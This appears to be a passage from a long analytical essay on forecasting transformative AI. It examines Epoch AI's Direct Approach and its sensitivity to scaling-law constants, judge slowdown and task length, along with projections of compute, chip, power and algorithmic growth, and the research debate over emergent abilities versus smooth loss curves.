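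C ∝ D^−(1/α + 1/β)

With the printed exponents, 1/0.34 + 1/0.28 is 6.5, so a target ten times smaller requires 10^6.5, or about three million, times the compute. With the refitted exponents, the power is 5.6. Since D is proportional to s/k, the required compute grows as (k/s)^6.5, and any multiplicative error in the judge's slowdown, s, or the task length, k, is raised to the same power.

The table shows how this affects the slowdown factor, with the length fixed at one paper. The first row is for an ideal judge.

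| Slowdown factor | Target, nats per token | FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues | FLOP, Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 4 × 10⁴² | 8 × 10³⁸ |
| 9.84 (15th percentile) | 0.003 | 1 × 10³⁶ | 2 × 10³³ |
| 53.1 (median) | 0.017 | 2 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 290 (85th percentile) | 0.091 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁵ |

With the older constants, the middle 70% of answers to a staff poll about how fast people notice machine-written text imply compute requirements that span nearly ten orders of magnitude. The bottom right figure is less compute than Meta used to train Llama 3, so anyone who accepts the method and doesn't think that transformative AI has already arrived can rule that combination out. The sufficiency argument really works only for the version in the top row, which requires far more compute than any forecast in this literature expects developers to use soon.

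The length of the task is just as uncertain. Epoch AI says it anchored its distribution to the length of a paper, but the 80% range runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The median is about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four papers, which raises the compute requirement with the older constants from 2 × 10³¹ to about 10³⁵ FLOP. If the length and the slowdown vary independently, their combined 80% range covers about 18 orders of magnitude of compute. That is close to the range of 20 or more that led Barnett to call Cotra's model uninformative.

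Epoch AI also varies the scaling law, giving each of its exponents a standard deviation of 0.05. With the other constants fixed, reaching a paper-length threshold takes about 10²⁷ FLOP if both exponents are one standard deviation high, and about 2 × 10³⁷ FLOP if both are one standard deviation low. Many such combinations would no longer fit the training runs used to derive the law, because changing one constant requires changing others to keep a good fit. This part of the spread is therefore wider than the data justify.

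Two adjustments then narrow the result. The first lowers the probability of small requirements, because developers had already trained models with about 10²⁵ FLOP without producing transformative AI. The second accounts for the figure being an upper bound. Epoch AI reduces each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, to five sevenths of its size, so a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP becomes about 10³². The argument about upper bounds supports lowering the requirements, but the fraction five sevenths is another judgement.

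### How far the inputs move the date

Convergence Analysis changed the inputs of Epoch AI's interactive model one at a time, starting from a version with a median date of 2033. Making the required text ten times longer, as if an AI had to pass for human over ten papers instead of one, moved the median to 2057. The slowdown factor is how many times slower expert judges are than an ideal one. Lowering its range from 6.6–433 to 5–100 moved the median only to 2039, but lowering it to 2–5 moved the median to 2076.

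These shifts are roughly what the 6.5th power implies. Ten times the text raises the compute requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude before the adjustments, and a slowdown of around 3 instead of 53 raises it by about eight. Changes in the other direction had little effect, and no setting the group tried gave a median earlier than 2025, because the model already excludes requirements that past training runs had met.

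The group called none of the values it tried wildly implausible. In a later exchange with readers, Convergence Analysis argued that the two-decade gap between the model's median and Cotra's was less significant than it looked, since reasonable changes to untested inputs could move the result by a few decades. On that argument, the two forecasts look more compatible only because neither is precise enough to conflict with the other.

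Convergence Analysis also tested the corrected scaling law, using a notebook from Barnett and Besiroglu's project because the interactive model didn't let users change the law. Replacing the 2022 constants with the refit lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, the same hundredfold drop as in the calculation above, and moved the median date from 2054 to 2044. Including the five outlying training runs that the refit leaves out lowered the requirement to 10³³ FLOP and moved the date to 2040.

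With the same 2022 scaling law, the notebook gave a median of 2054 and the interactive model gave 2033. That 21-year gap is twice as large as the change from correcting the scaling law. Convergence Analysis suspects that the two use different estimates for the slowdown and the length, and that they generate the compute requirements differently.

### Objections to the mathematics

Nuño Sempere, who reviewed the method for Epoch AI's project in 2023, called it elegant and recommended publishing it. But in his *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* he worried about how much in it could vary. The scaling law has four adjustable constants, plus E, plus the choice of formula, and he cited the old joke that four parameters can fit an elephant and a fifth can make it wiggle its trunk. He had no firm view on whether the law was overfitted. He expected most of the uncertainty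 to come from whether the law would continue to hold, and thought a forecast conditional on that was still worth having.

A reader of *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* objected that the constant E need not be the entropy of text. Barnett agreed that the loss of real models would probably level off above the entropy, because of limits such as how much text a model can consider at once. But he saw no fundamental problem as long as the class of models was rich enough.

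If models of this kind level off just 0.017 nats above the true entropy, their divergence never gets below the threshold, and no amount of compute makes their papers pass for human. Researchers can't measure E precisely enough to rule this out, since its standard error in the refit is almost twice the threshold. This objection could therefore remove the upper bound for this architecture, although a better architecture might have a lower floor.

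Sempere also disliked the model of the human judge. If people are predictably slow to update, they could notice this and correct for it. He thought it more likely that judges make errors, mistaking some evidence of a machine for evidence of a person. Such a judge could quickly become confident and be wrong, which a single multiplier for the amount of text doesn't describe well.

His objection about rare giveaways may matter more. The formula assumes that evidence comes in small pieces, so that the judge stops just past her threshold. He suggested that a model's output might be nearly perfect but occasionally contain an unmistakable flaw, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. He didn't expect such flaws to introduce much error.

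Developers measure loss on human text, but the judge reads the model's text, and that difference could matter a lot. Suppose a model is perfect except that at each step it gives 1.65% of its probability to tokens that no writer would use there. Its loss exceeds the entropy by −ln(1 − 0.0165), or 0.017 nats, which is the target. Yet its output would contain such a token about once every 60 tokens, or some 90 times in a paper, and any reader would notice on the first page. The example is extreme, because developers can suppress much of this by never letting the model pick very improbable tokens. But it shows that a loss 0.017 nats above the entropy doesn't by itself guarantee text that passes for human, even with a slow judge.

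Sempere thought ergodicity was a respectable simplification but wondered whether it holds for texts that announce new discoveries. A commenter on Barnett's post made the related point that much of what determines a text happened in the world before anyone started writing, and the model has no access to it. The commenter thought that ignoring this probably makes the forecast too early, and that fields such as mathematics and programming, where a model can easily try things out and get the result, would advance ahead of other fields.

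### Web text, papers and science

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to text collected mostly from the web, but the threshold concerns scientific papers. Loss differs from one kind of text to another, and the exponents may differ too. Barnett conceded this and said he had no data on how models scale on scientific writing. Epoch AI says it tried to account for the mismatch when choosing its inputs, so the staff poll had to cover this as well.

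The kind of text also matters because, as one commenter noted, the scaling law doesn't take data quality as an input, and AI companies have probably trained on all the scientific papers they can get. If they add more web text, the average loss may keep falling because the model improves on other kinds of text without improving on scientific papers. A model could then reach the target on average but miss it on papers. With a target as small as 0.017 nats, a modest difference between kinds of text would be enough to cause this.

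The next objection is that important papers aren't typical of the existing literature, since they go beyond it. A model that imitates the literature perfectly might only be good at restating what people already know. Barnett answered that he wanted to estimate how hard it is to train a model that thinks reliably over long stretches, and that models already produced novel work, such as GPT-3.5's poems. The poems show that models can do more than copy, but not that they can produce new work that also has to be correct, such as a physical law.

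Another commenter doubted that the length of a paper measures the thinking behind it. An equation that describes some part of nature may fit on one line, but finding it may require keeping a great deal in mind. If the relevant length is ten times that of the published text, the 6.5th power applies again. But a model that could produce a sound new paper in one pass would be doing in minutes what takes people months or years, so passing for human over the length of a paper might be a much higher bar than automating science requires.

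Barnett accepted most fully the objection that writing papers isn't doing science. Scientists spend heavily on instruments because they can't find out whether an idea is true by reading. Barnett's post reduces proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and collecting data to one step, writing a high-quality paper, on the grounds that a sound paper must come from a sound process. But a judge who sees only the text can't always tell whether anyone ran the experiment, so a worthless paper that convincingly reports invented measurements would pass the test.

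In reply, Barnett narrowed the claim. He said the method is meant to predict when language models will reason as reliably as people over long sequences, and that such models might not have a large scientific or economic effect immediately. He had assumed, without defending it, that good reasoners would lead to transformative AI, and he called that assumption questionable.

These concessions fit with Barnett's low expectations for the method as a forecasting tool, though he thought it reduced the uncertainty about dates slightly compared with Cotra's model. He personally estimated that training transformative AI with 2022 algorithms would take 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP, with 10⁴⁰ as a reasonable hard upper limit. He got these numbers by guessing how long a text Chinchilla could write coherently and extrapolating along the curve.

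## From a compute requirement to a calendar year

The Direct Approach estimates a training compute requirement. To convert it into a year, Epoch AI projects the effective compute of the largest training run in each coming year and finds the first year in which it exceeds the requirement. Effective compute is the money spent on the run multiplied by the number of FLOP a dollar buys and by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra's biological anchors model has the same structure but gets its requirement from biology.

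### How the simulation works

Epoch AI runs the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain input from a probability distribution. Its probability of transformative AI by 2050, for example, is the share of runs in which effective compute has passed the requirement by then.

Spending starts at $61 million for the largest run of 2023, a figure Epoch AI derived from a tentative guess at the cost of GPT-4. It then roughly triples each year, with an 80% range for annual growth of 146% to 246%. At that rate, spending would soon exceed world output, so the model makes it level off at a share of world output with a median of about 0.14%, or about $165 billion in 2023.

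For hardware, the model assumes a $5,000 chip that supplies 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar over its working life. Performance follows a projection for leading graphics processors, plus about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year for specialisation to AI work. Faster progress also makes chips obsolete sooner. A chip lasts three years if performance grows by 30% a year, and twelve years if performance stops growing.

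Epoch AI based its rate of algorithmic progress on computer vision, where the compute needed for a given result had fallen by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. It multiplied this rate by a staff estimate of how fast progress in potentially transformative models would be relative to computer vision. The median multiplier is about two thirds, which gives 0.27 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.8, each year. The model also caps the total gains, with a median cap of about five orders of magnitude.

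In 2023, $61 million bought about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At the assumed growth rate, spending reaches the median ceiling around 2030. After that, it can grow only as fast as the world economy, about 1.9% a year, so growth in effective compute has to come mainly from better chips and algorithms. If chips improve by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, growth in effective compute falls from about 0.9 orders of magnitude a year to about half that.

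### Adjusting the requirement

Before comparing the two sides, Epoch AI lowers the probability of requirements that past training runs should already have met. It treats the arrival of transformative AI as a random event that becomes more likely as training runs grow. If the requirement is T FLOP and the largest runs use C FLOP, the expected number of arrivals per year is (C/T)^0.3. The expected wait is therefore one year when the largest runs match the requirement, and smaller runs still have some chance of success.

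Epoch AI then considers a simplified history of eight years at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two at 10²³ and one at 10²⁵, all without transformative AI. This history would have had a probability of about 22% if the requirement were 10²⁵ FLOP, 0.2% if it were 10²³, and 95% if it were 10³⁰. Multiplying the original distribution by these probabilities removes almost all the weight on the lowest requirements and barely reduces the weight on the high ones.

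This history stops in 2023. Another year at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without transformative AI would cut the weight on a requirement of 10²⁷ FLOP by more than half, even ignoring better algorithms. Anyone who uses the model today and thinks transformative AI still hasn't arrived should repeat the update.

The second adjustment accounts for the compute requirement being an upper bound. It reduces the requirement's distance above 10²⁵ FLOP, in orders of magnitude, to five sevenths. Because the 2023 starting point is close to 10²⁵ FLOP, this shortens every wait by nearly two sevenths at a steady growth rate.

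With both adjustments, the model gives a median date of 2029. The probability of transformative AI is 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The 10th percentile is 2025 and the 90th is 2084. The spending ceiling helps explain this lopsided shape, since runs that don't reach the requirement during the years of fast growth may not reach it for decades.

These figures show what follows if the trends continue, and Epoch AI says they are not its staff's overall view of when transformative AI will arrive. The model leaves out the possibility of AI speeding up its own development, and Epoch AI notes that extrapolations of this kind can overstate the chance of very late dates.

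### The same curve with other people's growth rates

Hadshar replaced three inputs in an earlier version of the model with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest among experts and superforecasters. The scaling law and the threshold stayed the same.

| | Epoch AI | Tournament experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.09–0.20 |
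| Cost of the largest run, millions of dollars | 60 | 60 | 35 |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 5.7–19.5% | 6.4–11% |
| Median year of transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 65% | 53% |

The same loss curve thus gave median dates 29 years apart. Hadshar found that spending growth contributed most to the difference, followed closely by algorithmic progress.

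The comparison is rough. Epoch AI's ranges are meant to cover 80% of the probability, while the tournament's are meant to cover 90%. The tournament's question on algorithmic progress was about image classification. The tournament also closed in October 2022, before the research behind Epoch AI's inputs was available. Some forecasters argued that training costs had been stuck near $10 million for years. Others cited the Chinchilla result and reasoned that a shortage of text would keep models small and cheap.

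The low forecasts of spending have done badly. If the cost of the largest training run started at $35 million in 2024 and grew by 11% a year, it would reach $500 million around 2050. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost about that much.

In October 2023, Epoch AI switched from the spending trend for the largest training runs to the trend for all significant ones, which raised its range for spending growth from 34–91% to 146–246% a year. It also raised its range for algorithmic progress slightly. The median is now seven years earlier than in Hadshar's runs. The change log lists other fixes to the model, but none changed the scaling law. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, which is at the top of the revised range.

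The inputs explain only part of the disagreement with the superforecasters, whose direct answer for 2070 was 3.75%. Replacing Epoch AI's inputs with theirs lowers the model's figure from 76% to 53%, which closes about a third of the gap.

### Years per order of magnitude

A simple formula shows how the growth rate affects the date. Let R be the base-10 logarithm of the requirement, E₀ the logarithm of today's effective compute, and g the growth in orders of magnitude per year. If g is constant, the wait is

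t = (R − E₀) / g

so an uncertainty of ΔR orders in the requirement becomes an uncertainty of

Δt = ΔR / g

years in the date. An error in g works differently, because it changes the whole wait in proportion. Halving the growth rate doubles the wait, however precisely someone knows the requirement.

Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude. If algorithms add a factor of three, or 0.48 orders, effective compute grows by about 1.2 orders a year. At that rate, an uncertainty of ten orders of magnitude in the compute requirement spans 8 years. The superforecasters' inputs imply much slower growth. The midpoints of their ranges give about 0.10 orders a year from algorithms, after the adjustment for computer vision, and 0.04 from spending. With 0.17 from hardware, the total is about 0.3 orders a year, and the same uncertainty spans 33 years.

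The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer the growth rate from a shift in the date. In the test by Convergence Analysis, correcting the scaling law lowered the compute requirement by two orders of magnitude and moved the median date ten years earlier. That corresponds to growth of only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which is slow enough to suggest that spending has reached its ceiling by then.

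### Training compute in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six times. This trend describes the largest training runs, and the best model doesn't always come from one of them.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT generations had each used about a hundred times the compute of the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing that pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining.

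The explanation is post-training. Developers had typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. In 2024 they found ways to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this let them reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one that cost $200 million to pretrain. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and applying the new post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and more experiments.

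Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon be as large as the rest of the budget. Epoch's best guess was that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. Even if Epoch is right, the episode matters for a forecast based on loss, because the scaling law links pretraining compute to the loss on text and has no term for compute that improves a model in other ways.

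Outsiders also know less about recent models. In July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The fivefold annual trend implies a record of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year after Grok 4. Larger runs may well have taken place without being counted, since Epoch AI includes only publicly announced models whose training compute it can estimate. Without estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, any figure for the current growth rate is itself partly an extrapolation.

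### Chips, power and money

Some of the past growth in training compute came from longer training runs. Runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. Developers should reach that limit around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in compute becomes about 3.6-fold, or 0.55 orders of magnitude a year, unless developers add chips faster.

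The supply of chips is growing more slowly than that. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The largest run can outpace the supply for a while by taking a growing share of all chips, and the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. But if training compute eventually grows only as fast as chip sales, it adds 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, ten orders would then take about 11 years.

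*Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so forecasters can already see some of the capacity for 2028 under construction. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

OpenAI's internal forecasts show its data centre power rising from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* calculates that power would grow 2.5 times a year if it reached 12 gigawatts, compared with three times a year from 2023 to 2025. Computing capacity can grow faster than power because newer chips are more efficient.

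Money may become the tighter limit. According to a June 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to borrow, raise capital or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace. Some of the new capacity also goes to running existing models, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens from these models appears to be growing much faster than supply. Even within research budgets, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that most compute spending goes to other work, so total spending can rise without a larger training run.

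*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an online projection, describes a slower path on which 2031 models use only 11 times the pretraining compute of 2028 models. That is growth of 0.35 orders of magnitude a year, half the recent rate. The 2031 models would also have only a fifteenth of the training data they need.

### How fast algorithms improve

The algorithmic factor is the least certain. Researchers usually define it as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and finds error bars that run from 1.1 to 300 times a year.

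Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show where much of this uncertainty comes from. They combined scores on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and measured how capability rises with compute among models trained by the same recipe. They attributed the remaining improvement over time to algorithms. At fixed compute, capability rose by 0.297 units a year, and each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute raised it by 0.168 units. Dividing the first number by the second and taking the exponential gives the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, which is about six.

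The 0.168 is an average over three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Because it is a divisor inside an exponential, small errors in it have large effects. Using one family alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and using another gives a factor of 20.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, instead tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each capability level. That compute falls by a factor of 16 a year in the median trend across levels, and by a factor of 60 in a weighted average. These estimates can be badly wrong when they rely on few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a factor of 5¹², or over 200 million.

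The last column of the table applies the years-per-order rule, with training compute growing fivefold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range given | Years to cover ten orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 (a 2024 study that MIRI calls canonical) | 3 | 1.5–64 | 8.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1–50 | 6.8 |
| Best guess in Epoch AI's review | 10 | 2–50 | 5.9 |
| MIRI, median and weighted average | 16–60 | 2–200 for the coming year | 4.1–5.3 |

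The higher figures are hard to use in a loss-based forecast. They come from benchmark scores and partly reflect post-training, whereas the forecast depends on how much less compute is needed to reach a given loss on text. The review also suggests that most of the progress may come from better training data, including text written by larger models. Training on different text can raise benchmark scores without moving a model along the curve that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. The pretraining estimate of about three is therefore the safer choice for this purpose.

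Epoch AI's simulation also assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that it depends on scale. According to the review, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM in experiments at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the total efficiency gain from old to modern methods is more than 20,000-fold. The switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from rebalancing model size and data, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla.

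That extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, so its exact figures are poorly supported. If the pattern holds, however, growing compute causes part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress. A slowdown in spending would then slow algorithmic progress too, and forecasts that sample the two rates independently would overestimate progress in their slow scenarios. Sarma and colleagues add that companies may keep the most important techniques secret, which makes algorithmic progress hard to forecast.

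### How much of the date comes from the curve

Suppose everyone agreed that the requirement was exactly 10³² FLOP. Starting from 2.4 × 10²⁵ in 2023, effective compute would have to grow by 6.6 orders of magnitude. It would reach the requirement in 2028 or 2029 at 1.2 orders of magnitude a year and in 2045 at 0.3, so the growth rate alone moves the date by about 17 years.

If growth is held at 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, the date depends on the compute requirement. For a paper-length text, the scaling law's original and corrected constants give requirements about two orders of magnitude apart, which is less than two years of growth. The middle 70% of Epoch AI's staff poll on the slowdown factor spans almost ten orders of magnitude in the requirement, or eight years. At 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, these differences become about seven years and a little over thirty.

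The fitted law contributes least to the spread on these figures. Its share is probably more than two orders of magnitude, because both sets of constants assume that the formula holds for training runs at least several hundred thousand times larger than Chinchilla's. The law's small exponents also magnify errors in the other inputs to the compute requirement.

Errors in the compute requirement matter less when effective compute grows faster. If it grows by 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, as the review's best guess for algorithms would imply, an error of ten orders of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by only about six years. A forecaster who expects that pace to last can predict an early date with almost any threshold, and most of the confidence in that date comes from the growth rate.

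## Abrupt gains on tasks while loss falls smoothly

On many tests, ability hasn't improved as steadily as loss. Models did no better than chance across several orders of magnitude of compute, and then larger ones did much better. The simplest way to predict an ability from a projected loss is to assume that the two improve equally steadily, and that assumption fails on these tests.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected such cases from earlier work. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Its main chart plots scores against training compute for eight tasks and five model families. The models saw a few solved examples in the prompt and had no further training on the task.

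OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models did so until about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did substantially better. In both cases, extrapolating from the smaller models' flat scores would not have predicted the improvement.

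Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and that further scaling might produce more of them. They pointed to dozens of tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, on which even the largest models of the time still did no better than chance. They did not claim that scaling would enable models to do all of these tasks.

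### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came mainly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is n tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model's loss on each of those tokens is ℓ, it gives the right token a probability of p = e^(−ℓ). If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is

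pⁿ = e^(−nℓ)

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per answer token, nats | Wrong tokens, on average | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 67% |

The model improves a great deal between the first two rows, but the share of correct answers hardly changes. Between the last two rows, an eight-percentage-point gain in per-token accuracy raises that share from 12% to 67%. Small test sets make the early gains even harder to see. A model that gets 70% of tokens right would produce a correct answer about once in 1,250 attempts, so it would most likely score zero on a 200-question test.

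Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy on the longer answers appeared to jump, but when the researchers counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer.

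Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench. More than 92% appeared under just two metrics: exact match, which requires the whole answer to be right, and multiple-choice grading, which gives a point only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. They also created apparent jumps in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric. In the paper, they write that emergence "may not be" a fundamental property of scaling. Schaeffer was less cautious in an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), where he said the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

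The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue. All-or-nothing scoring explains why early progress is invisible, but not why some tasks then improve so quickly. Going from 1% to 67% correct requires the loss on the answer tokens to fall elevenfold, however long the answer is. A longer answer delays the rise in accuracy but doesn't make it steeper on a logarithmic compute axis. If that loss fell as slowly as the reducible loss in the 2022 scaling law, by about 30% for every tenfold increase in compute, the rise would take nearly seven orders of magnitude of compute. For accuracy to rise that much within one or two orders of magnitude, the loss on the task itself must fall much faster than the average loss on text.

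### Why forecasters still need the abrupt metric

A smoother metric removes the jump from the chart, but it doesn't make the model useful any earlier. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Forecasters of economic transformation need to know when models will complete whole tasks correctly, and the abrupt metric measures whether they do. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about policy, where the measure that matters may be inherently discontinuous.

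The smooth metric could still help if a forecaster extrapolated it and then converted the result into a success rate. Wei and colleagues had already tried something similar on six BIG-Bench tasks. The loss on correct answers improved in small models whose scores were still at chance, but they could not use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. The conversion magnifies forecasting errors, especially on long tasks, where mistakes compound. In the 20-token example, a forecaster who predicts 0.96 per token when the true value is 0.98 will expect 44% of answers to be correct instead of 67%.

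The success rate a model needs also depends on its use. If software can check the answers automatically, a model that is right 12% of the time could produce at least one correct answer in 20 independent attempts more than 90% of the time. For work that is expensive to check, 67% may be too low. So the same smooth curve can imply different dates for different kinds of work.

Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, because the score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4%, but also raises that of one wrong answer from 1% to 5%. The model now predicts the correct text better but gets the question wrong.

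*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. Once the researchers compared the correct answer with the other options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that strong. Switching to the Brier score, a continuous measure of the squared error in the model's probabilities, didn't restore the strong correlation, although the 2023 paper, whose three authors all worked on this study too, had used that score to make jumps disappear. These results concern individual questions, though, and curves fitted to whole benchmarks average out some of the noise.

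### A threshold in the loss

Compute is an imperfect horizontal axis for these charts. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, scored above chance while two larger models trained with more compute did not. They suggested that better data or a different architecture might explain this. If loss captures how much a model has learned, plotting scores against loss should put such models on the same curve.

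Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by training more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. All the models used the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text. The team trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested each about every 43 billion tokens. It trained the other 28 on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The 12 test sets covered factual questions, common sense, reading, exams and mathematical word problems.

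Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight of the twelve test sets, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, then improved. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. None of the 28 smaller training runs scored clearly above chance on them.

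Du and colleagues then repeated the analysis of the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability that the models assigned to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this isn't progress on the task. On a four-option exam whose correct answers are spread evenly, a model that always gives option A 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model scores better even though it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They think the smooth Brier curves in the 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues include improvement of this kind, and that only the largest model there beat chance, but this interpretation depends on a guess about how the score was normalised.

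Snell and colleagues also still found jumps on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, when they used a continuous metric based on probabilities. All-or-nothing scoring explains the jumps well on arithmetic and other tasks with long exact answers, but not on every multiple-choice exam.

Other researchers have looked for abrupt changes inside the models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including vocabulary and word length, change suddenly at the same time, and interprets this as a real reorganisation. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) argues that the only way to tell whether a network has a new ability is to examine what it has learned, and that the average loss may look smooth because the network is acquiring several abilities at once.

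A model can improve abruptly on a task while its overall loss falls smoothly, because the task may make up very little of the text. Suppose answers to arithmetic problems make up one in every 100,000 tokens, and the loss on them suddenly falls from 2.3 nats to 0.1. The average loss over all text then falls by 0.000022 nats, too little to notice on a scaling curve.

The 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. For dating transformative AI, though, whether anyone can predict a jump matters more than what causes it.

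### Why one threshold doesn't give the next

Du and colleagues describe an emergent ability with a function that is zero while the loss is above a threshold η and rises once the loss falls below it. Researchers can estimate η only after they have models on both sides of it. Until then, every score is at chance, and the data are consistent with any η below the lowest loss tested, or with the ability never appearing.

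Experts have misinterpreted chance-level scores. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. According to Wei and colleagues, PaLM later scored above chance with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3 and no major change of architecture. A forecaster who accepted the developers' explanation would have wrongly expected scaling to fail on this task.

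The loss threshold of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other tasks or developers. The four test sets that shared it contain only two kinds of problem, each in two languages. Du and colleagues warn that losses from different training texts or tokenizers aren't directly comparable, so another developer's model could have a loss of 2.2 and a different level of ability. They also say that new thresholds aren't guaranteed at larger scales.

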